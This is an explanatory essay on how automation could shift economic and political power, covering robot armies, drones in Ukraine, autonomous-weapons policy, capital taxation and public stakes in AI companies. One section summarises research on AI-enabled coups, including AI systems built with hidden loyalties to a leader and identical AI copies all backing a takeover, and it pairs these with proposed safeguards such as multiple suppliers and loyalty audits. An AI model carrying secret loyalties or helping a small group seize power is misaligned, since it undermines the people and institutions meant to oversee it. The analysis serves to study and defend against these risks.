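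Governments could face strong pressure to spend less on people. By Binder's figures, an economy doubles every year if it reinvests everything and every 20 months if half its output is consumed. After five years, the economy that reinvested everything would be 32 times its original size, and the other would be eight times. A government that gave its people half of all output could end up facing a rival with four times its industrial output.

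These examples probably exaggerate how easily a small country could become a great power. Such a country would still need chips and machine tools from abroad, and a larger neighbour might invade before losing its advantage. Nuclear weapons also limit the advantage of having more factories. A country that could destroy its rival's main cities would be dangerous to attack even if it produced only a quarter as much, unless the rival could reliably stop its missiles.

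### Who a robot army would obey

Legally, a robot army would answer to the government that bought it. In practice, the commander who gives the orders, the manufacturer that supplies spare parts and the engineers who update the software could each have some control over it.

*AI-enabled coups* (2025) examines how a small group might seize power using AI that outperforms the best human experts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally, that somebody could build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters, and think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

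In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), Davidson describes three forms such a coup could take. Somebody could turn a country's existing military systems against its government, a private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

Replacing people with copies of one AI system is dangerous because the copies would tend to make the same decision. Suppose a coup needs the support of 20 officers, and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing. The chance that all 20 agree is about one in a million. If 20 copies of one system hold those posts and all respond the same way, the chance is 50%. Real officers also influence one another, so the true difference would be smaller, but a plotter would still have to win over far fewer independent decision-makers.

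For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If a coup needed three of four suppliers' systems and each had a 10% chance of being compromised, the risk would be about 0.4%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. That benefit disappears if all four suppliers build on the same underlying model, or if a quarter of the robots would be enough to seize the capital city. They also propose enforceable rules against misuse, audits to look for secret loyalties, principles for how governments may use advanced AI, and giving more than one institution access to the best systems.

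A harder problem is what the robots should do when a legitimate commander gives an illegal order. In June 2026 President Trump told the Defense Department to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Such systems might resist a rogue engineer, but they would not protect against a coup by the person at the top of the chain. Robots that refused illegal orders would offer some protection, but a person or company would have to decide in advance which orders counted as illegal, and would gain influence over the army by doing so.

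The US government and Anthropic have already fought over whether an AI company can restrict how the military uses its technology. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use it for anything the Pentagon considered lawful, and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web. There are good reasons not to let a private company decide how an elected government defends the country. But if companies aren't allowed to refuse military uses of their AI, and machines replace soldiers who could refuse orders, fewer people will be able to stop an abuse.

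Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind, and the most worrying versions require AI and robots far more capable than those armies have now. But much less advanced systems could still reduce the number of people a plotter needs.

### Drones and soldiers in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how far machines have replaced soldiers and where they still can't. According to The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026), drones caused about 70% of the 46,230 Russian casualties that Ukraine's General Staff counted in September. Ukraine's Defence Ministry bases the total of 302,000 since January on video recordings, but the figure calls for some caution because it comes from one side of the war. Drones now quickly find and hit tanks and other vehicles in a "kill zone" up to 20 kilometres deep near the front.

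Fighting this way takes enormous numbers of machines. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian serviceman and former member of parliament, expects the country to make 8–9 million small attack drones in 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). At that rate, Ukraine would have built more than 20 of them for every casualty in the ministry's count. This is only a rough comparison, because some of these drones hit equipment or never reached the front, and other types of drone caused some of the casualties. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries to Ukraine's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times as large as in the same period of 2025, which is a rise of about 270%, not the 370% in the headline.

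Ground robots are also spreading quickly. In Ukraine, they completed 31,398 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most of these were supply runs, which have become too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. Robots also evacuate the wounded, lay mines and attack. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones. Ryan (2026) describes the attack as a prominent early experiment in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*.

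One Ukrainian corps aims to replace about a third of its frontline troops with machines by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *Unmanned frontline*. Its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, says infantry now do only about 10% of the tasks they did before drones became widespread. But ground robots struggle on difficult terrain, factories can't make enough of them, and Ukraine still needs infantry for many tasks.

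Armies also need soldiers away from the front. A pilot steers a typical small attack drone by watching video from its camera, and other people plan missions, carry batteries and repair damaged machines. Most of them are in less danger than infantry, but they can still refuse to work.

This may change partly because jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone, which gives a military advantage to drones that can find their targets alone. The Pentagon defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human help. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (War on the Rocks, 2025), by a former official whose office rewrote the US policy, explains that the policy does not require a human to approve each attack, although many people believe it does. Some autonomous weapons need two additional reviews by senior officials, one before development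 and one before use. The policy also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves much room for interpretation. Trump's June memo ordered an update to the policy.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States plans to bring its scattered drone programmes together in an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

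The command doesn't exist yet. Vincent writes that creating it requires a law, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president could create it without one, though the Senate would have to confirm its commander. Some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation either way. Support in Congress looked doubtful in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

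For now, military plans for robots create new jobs as well as replacing old ones. The US Army intends to add drone and robotics specialists to all suitable units, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). But the Pentagon is funding software that would let one person direct many kinds of unmanned vehicles with plain-language commands, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports. If one operator can direct 50 drones, a force of 10,000 drones needs 200 operators instead of 10,000. A commander who wanted to misuse the drones would then have far fewer people to persuade or replace.

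### The November 2026 decision in Geneva

Governments have only begun to write international rules for lethal autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an agreement on them. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them.

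Government experts will recommend whether the result should be binding, so a treaty is still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in October, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Committee wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to limit the rest.

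Even a strong treaty might do little to preserve citizens' leverage. The talks concern humanitarian law, which applies to armed conflict, so a treaty might not cover police robots that break up a protest. A requirement for meaningful human control would leave some people able to refuse to carry out an attack, but a government could meet it with a few carefully chosen operators.

### The power to disrupt

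Trammell and Patel doubt that people must remain useful to remain powerful. They argue that power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production, and that many people may be able to destroy even if few are needed to produce. They suggest that a society could deliberately give its citizens enough power to demand a say in its laws, just as people could go to the gym once physical work no longer kept them fit.

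Work is not the only possible source of leverage. In the last row of the table, repression costs the elite $5 and conceding costs $45. If people could disrupt $10 of output, the elite would have reason to concede up to $10 to prevent it. Repression would cost more than the full $45 concession only if people could disrupt more than $40 of output.

The elite could also spend money guarding its machines, or finding and disarming the people who threatened them. A government that feared its citizens would have good reason to watch them closely, and AI would make surveillance much cheaper.

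Relying on destructive power is also extremely dangerous. Trammell and Patel themselves mention the worry that AI could help more people make biological weapons. If a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 63%.

A strike usually needs the support of many people, so a few reckless ones cannot use it alone. Strikers also lose their pay, which gives them a reason to settle, and most of the damage stops when they return to work. By contrast, a weapon that one person can use gives the most power to whoever is most willing to use it, and nobody can undo the harm.

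Trammell and Patel want a form of power too weak "to bring the world to its knees", but they don't explain how to create it. Such power would have to depend on many people acting together, cause only limited and reversible harm, and be hard for the government to take away. One possibility is switches that let large groups of citizens stop machines, but these would work only if the people guarding the machines, or the software running them, acted on the signal.

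## Ways to spread income from machines and control over them

A government that wants everyone to benefit from automation can give people income from the machines, a say over them, or both. Suppose one woman gets $1,000 a month from the government, while her neighbour gets $1,000 a month in dividends from shares she owns. Parliament can end the first woman's payments by changing a budget, but it would have to tax or seize the neighbour's property to take away her income. The neighbour can also vote at shareholder meetings.

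### Five proposals, from least to most control

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. Philanthropy gives the least, since owners keep the machines and give away some of the earnings. With a *universal basic income*, the government taxes the owners and pays everyone cash. With a *sovereign wealth fund*, the government owns shares and pays out or spends what they earn. *Universal basic capital* gives each citizen income-producing assets, such as shares, perhaps with limits on selling them. Citizens would have the most control if they also had switches that could shut down some of the machines.

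| Proposal | Who owns the capital | Who votes the shares | Who can stop the payments | If the company moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Existing owners | Existing owners | Each donor | Donors decide whether to keep giving |
| Basic income | Existing owners | Existing owners | The government | The government may lose the tax revenue |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The fund's managers | The government | The fund still gets dividends |
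| Basic capital | Each citizen | Each citizen | The company, by cutting everyone's dividends, or a government that seizes shares | Citizens still get dividends |
| Basic capital with switches | Each citizen | Each citizen | The same, but citizens can respond by stopping machines | Dividends continue, but the switches may stop working |

Philanthropy could involve very large sums. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's cofounders have all committed to giving away 80% of their wealth, and its employees have pledged billions of dollars of shares, which the company is matching. But donors choose who gets the money, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on donors' generosity.

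The ranking is less clear in the middle. If every American owned an equal stake in a company, each would have about one vote in 340 million, and few would bother to use it. A public fund that voted all those shares together could change what the company did, so citizens would have more influence through the fund than through their own shares, provided they controlled the fund.

Trammell and Ho include the switches mainly to show how far citizens' control could go, and they warn of immense risks. Suppose 600,000 people each had a switch for one chip in a gigawatt data centre. At the rents of November 2026, one person could cost the owner about $230 a day by switching off a chip, while all of them together could stop the whole site. As in a strike, their leverage would grow with the number of people who joined. However, large AI jobs run on thousands of chips at once, and losing a few can interrupt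 the whole job. A hacker who broke into the switching system could also turn everything off, including computers that hospitals or power grids relied on. Switches that destroyed equipment would be far more dangerous, because nobody could undo a mistake.

### How Alaska and Norway share their oil money

Alaska and Norway both built public funds from oil revenue but use the money differently. Alaska created its fund by constitutional amendment in 1976, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* reports that the fund pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year in cash. The constitution protects the fund's principal, but the legislature decides how much to pay out each year, so residents have no secure right to a particular amount.

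Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). If Norway paid out 3% of that in cash each year, each citizen would get about $11,700. Instead, it spends the money on public services. Trammell and Ho compare this to *universal basic services*, a proposal to give everyone free access to necessities such as housing and food. The central bank manages the fund and votes its shares, and parliament decides how much to spend.

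Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests abroad, so it can keep its stake in a foreign company that moves to another country. Hill and Menke report in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that the fund's returns now contribute more to the Norwegian budget than oil earnings do.

### Why give people assets instead of cash

People who want more security than a basic income offers could use some of that income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the state to provide the assets itself. Many people might save too little, because they are used to being able to earn wages and trust the state to look after them. Widespread ownership might also protect people who own nothing, by making it harder for a few rich owners to dominate politics. And a large public fund might invest more cheaply, or buy shares in private companies that don't accept small investors.

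Different reasons for spreading ownership support different policies. If people save too little, the state has to stop them from selling their shares or borrowing against them, or many will soon have neither shares nor wages. If the aim is to limit the power of the rich, the shares need to carry voting rights. If the problem is the cost of investing, one public fund may be better than millions of small accounts.

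### Raising revenue when wages shrink

Any of these policies except philanthropy needs public money or shares, and today's governments raise much of their money by taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could bring in:

maximum revenue ÷ total income = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people cut their work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the government can raise up to 49% of total income from a tax on wages when the labour share is 65%, but only 9.5% when it is 10%. US taxes come to about 25% of GDP, and a tax on wages could not raise that much if the labour share fell below about 29%.

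Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption while people still do most of the consuming. Americans spend about two-thirds of total income on consumption, so a 37.5% tax on everything they buy would raise as much as all current US taxes. If owners reinvested so much that consumption fell to a quarter of total income, raising the same share of income would take a 100% tax, which would double prices.

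Very high consumption tax rates encourage people to evade the tax or avoid buying things. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of someone who washes dishes by hand because the tax makes a dishwasher too expensive. They suggest that governments may need to tax different goods at different rates, which most economists now think isn't worth the trouble.

They also distinguish taxes on machines from taxes on consumers' purchases of what machines produce. An annual tax on robots or compute discourages investment in them. A tax on the tokens that AI models produce avoids this if it applies only when a consumer buys them. Someone who pays for an AI tutor would pay the tax, but a bakery that used AI to plan its batches would not.

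### Why taxing capital slows an automated economy more

In today's economy, a tax that reduces saving makes a country poorer than it would have been, but has little effect on its long-run growth. Suppose a country saves 10% of its income and grows by 2% a year, thanks to better technology. If a tax on capital cuts saving to 8%, the capital stock settles at four years' income instead of five. With σ at 1 and a capital share of 30%, income ends up about 9% lower than it would have been without the tax, but still grows by 2% a year.

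Trammell and Patel point out that the effect of lower saving changes when growth comes from accumulating machines. If machines earn 20% a year and their owners reinvest 90% of the earnings, the economy grows by 18% a year. If a tax again cuts saving by a fifth, from 90% to 72%, growth falls to 14.4%. The economy is then 46% smaller after 20 years than it would have been without the tax, and 79% smaller after 50 years.

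That is a large loss, but even the taxed economy would be more than 800 times its original size after 50 years. A country with enough for everyone might accept slower growth to make society more equal, unless it feared a rival that kept growing at 18%.

### What a flat consumption tax leaves unequal

A flat tax on consumption doesn't reduce the reward for saving. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 20% by saving it for a year. Without taxes, that person can buy $100 of goods now or $120 next year. With a 100% consumption tax, the choice is $50 now or $60 next year, so saving still buys 20% more. With a 50% tax on capital income instead, the choice is $100 now or $110 next year, which halves the reward.

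If the government divides the revenue from a consumption tax equally, people who own nothing also have an income. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, a high enough consumption tax could make everybody's consumption almost equal without reducing growth. But a new consumption tax reduces what existing savings can buy, so it is partly a hidden tax on wealth. A pensioner who paid income tax for decades would understandably object to being taxed again when she spent her savings.

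The tax also allows ownership to become more concentrated. In the earlier example, two families each start with $1 million, and one saves 90% of its income while the other saves 50%. With a 100% consumption tax, the thrifty family pays $10,000 in tax in the first year and the other pays $50,000, although they are equally rich. If they keep saving at the same rates, the thrifty family still has about 33 times as much capital as the other after 50 years.

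Trammell and Patel therefore recommend a *progressive* tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes. A yearly tax of about 7% on the thrifty family's wealth would keep the two families level, if the tax didn't change how much they saved. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the ordinary return on capital only if consumption taxes couldn't raise enough. They disagree mainly because their aims differ. Korinek and Lockwood's model measures what people consume, whereas Trammell and Patel also care about who controls the machines.

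### Inheritance and land

Taxes on large inheritances would probably discourage saving less than taxes on the capital of living people. Trammell and Patel argue this on the grounds that people generally care less about their heirs' spending than their own, and that about half of the money people leave behind is left only because they died before spending it. The government could use the revenue to give every newborn some capital. However, the tax would raise little if AI helped rich people live much longer.

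Land taxes don't slow growth, and owners can't avoid them by moving land abroad, but the taxes can't raise more than the land earns. If a hectare rents for $800 a year, a tax of $800 takes all of the owner's rent, and nobody would want to own the land if the tax were $900. Natural resources other than urban land bring in less than 5% of world income, so a tax on them could help pay for public services but couldn't do much to limit inequality.

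Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to other things that are hard to reproduce, such as radio frequencies, satellite orbits and unique datasets, and to monopoly profits. Taxing income from these sources is efficient only if the government can tell it apart from ordinary returns on investment. A chip plant that earns triple its usual profit in a shortage may look like a monopoly, but investors may have built it only because they hoped for such years.

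### "Harvesting" AI capital

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems control most capital and use much of its output for their own purposes. Most capital could also belong to a few people who already have everything they want to buy and reinvest the rest of their income. In either case, a consumption tax would miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax capital directly. They compare taxing capital to deciding how much wood to cut from a growing forest.

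In the simplest model, the best yearly tax on capital owned by AI systems equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. Suppose AI systems own $1 trillion of machines, which grow by 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax gives people $48 billion in the first year and reduces the capital's yearly growth to 15.2%. A 10% tax gives them $120 billion in the first year but reduces growth to 8%, so from the sixteenth year on, the 10% tax raises less each year than the 4% tax would.

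With other common assumptions about how people value future income, the best tax rate in the model is about 11%, because people who will be much richer later have less reason to wait. The bigger uncertainty is whether a government could collect the tax at all. The model assumes it could, even in a world where AI systems own everything.

### How fast capital could leave

A government that raises taxes on capital also risks owners building their next machines in another country. Suppose an investor has $100 billion of machines in each of two countries, and one raises its tax on capital. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new ones in the other country.

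At a return of 5%, the foreign stock grows to twice the size of the domestic one after about 14 years if the investor reinvests only the foreign earnings, or a little over eight years if they also invest the domestic earnings abroad. Trammell and Patel estimate around a decade. At a return of 100%, this takes at most a year, so a government would have hardly any time to notice the problem and change its tax.

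Investors can move capital out of a country more easily if the machines they own there wear out or become obsolete quickly. If a country's capital consisted of chips that lost 30% of their value each year, about half of that value would be gone in two years unless investors replaced the chips. Full automation would also let companies build factories where few skilled people live, perhaps even at sea or in space. For now, the slow construction of power plants and grid connections limits how fast AI companies can move.

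Trammell and Patel conclude that countries would need to coordinate their taxes on capital. Strong countries have forced others to cooperate before. A 2010 US law threatened a 30% tax on payments from the United States to foreign banks that hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But a tax haven that attracted most of the world's robots could soon become richer and better armed than the countries trying to punish it.

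A fund or citizen that owns shares in the company is less exposed to capital flight, since the dividends don't depend on where the machines are. But the country the machines move to could still tax the company heavily or refuse to recognise its foreign shareholders.

### Public stakes in AI companies: the proposals of 2026

AI companies have suggested some of these policies. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". They include a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the plan leaves open where the fund would get its money. Separately, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each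 year in shares. A fund that kept all these shares would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27.

Altman has also suggested that every leading US AI developer give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill of 18 June would take 50% of the stock of the biggest AI companies in a one-time tax, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The tax would apply to leading AI companies with yearly revenue of at least $200 million, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. The table shows what each American would receive if a fund paid out 5% of its value each year, as Sanders proposes.

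| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 |
| 5% of six large companies | $800 billion | $120 |
| 50% of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | $1,020 |

The $800 billion is Hill and Menke's estimate for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They think Altman's plan is far too small, partly because they understand it as a fund that would eventually run out. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year and share prices rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years and have nothing left. If it instead paid out 5% of the fund's value each year, it would raise about $540 billion and still have $1.24 trillion.

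Even the payments in the table may be hard to make. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026), so it has no profits to pay as dividends. A fund could sell shares instead, but OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing. Until it lists, a donated stake has no agreed market price, as Fortune (2026) noted in June.

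None of these plans has become law. The Sanders bill is unlikely to pass, according to The New Republic, although Fortune (2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June supported requiring AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. When TIME asked President Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. As of July, Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with his administration.

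Other proposals would rely on taxes. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). In August, the British MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

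### Who would control the fund

The Sanders bill would give a seven-member commission the power to vote half the shares in the biggest AI companies. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders wants the commission to block decisions that would hurt Americans. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* warns that the commission would have sweeping influence over the AI sector and beyond. A president who gained control of the commission could influence AI companies as their regulator, customer and largest shareholder, which would make it harder for anyone to refuse an abusive order.

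The US government already has stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told the network that the government can't be a neutral referee if it has a stake in the teams. He also objects that it bought these stakes without Congress's approval.

Public investment can make money. The US government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and by October 2026 the stake was worth roughly $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. It had been worth as much as $61 billion before Intel's share price fell sharply, so a fund that depended on a few AI companies would be a risky source of basic income.

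The Intel deal gave the government no seat on the company's board. A fund like Norway's, which owns small stakes in thousands of companies, is harder for politicians to misuse but gives citizens little say over any one company.

### Whether public stakes would discourage investment

Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies don't fit the model of Alaska's or Norway's fund. Those funds began with revenue from a natural resource, whereas investors paid for AI companies' chips and research. If the government takes half of the shares, investors may expect it to do so again.

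In theory, a one-time tax that nobody expects doesn't discourage investment, because it applies only to what people have already built. Korinek and Lockwood reject such taxes as impractical because governments can't credibly promise not to repeat them. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million to build and investors expect it to be worth $110 million. If they see more than an 18% chance that the government will take half its value, they are better off not building it.

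The government could avoid this problem by buying shares at the market price, as Norway did with its oil revenue. But the US government spends more than it collects, and Zuckerman objects that an American fund would be financed by debt. Borrowing to buy shares would make money only if the shares earned more than the interest on the loans.

Korinek and Lockwood still see a good case for acquiring shares early, because they act as insurance. If AI stalls, the shares earn little, but most people still have wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares are likely to earn much more just as tax revenue from wages falls.

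### People in countries with little AI capital

An American basic income or public fund would not help a call-centre worker in the Philippines who lost her job to an American company's AI. Her government could try to tax capital, but it has few AI companies to tax. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution between countries to become more valuable as poor countries stop catching up with rich ones, but they consider it even more utopian than a global tax on capital.

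A country without AI companies can still buy shares in foreign ones, but a poor country can't buy many. If average income is $2,000 a year and the government invests 2% of it abroad, it invests $40 per person each year. At an annual return of 10%, the fund would hold about $640 per person after ten years, compared with $390,000 per person in Norway's fund. Paying out 5% of the fund would then give each person $32 a year.

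Taxing AI services where people use them may be more practical. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing the final customer, which would let the Philippines tax subscriptions to an American AI model even if every chip was in Texas. But the revenue would depend on how much people in the Philippines could afford to spend, and many of them would have lost their wages.
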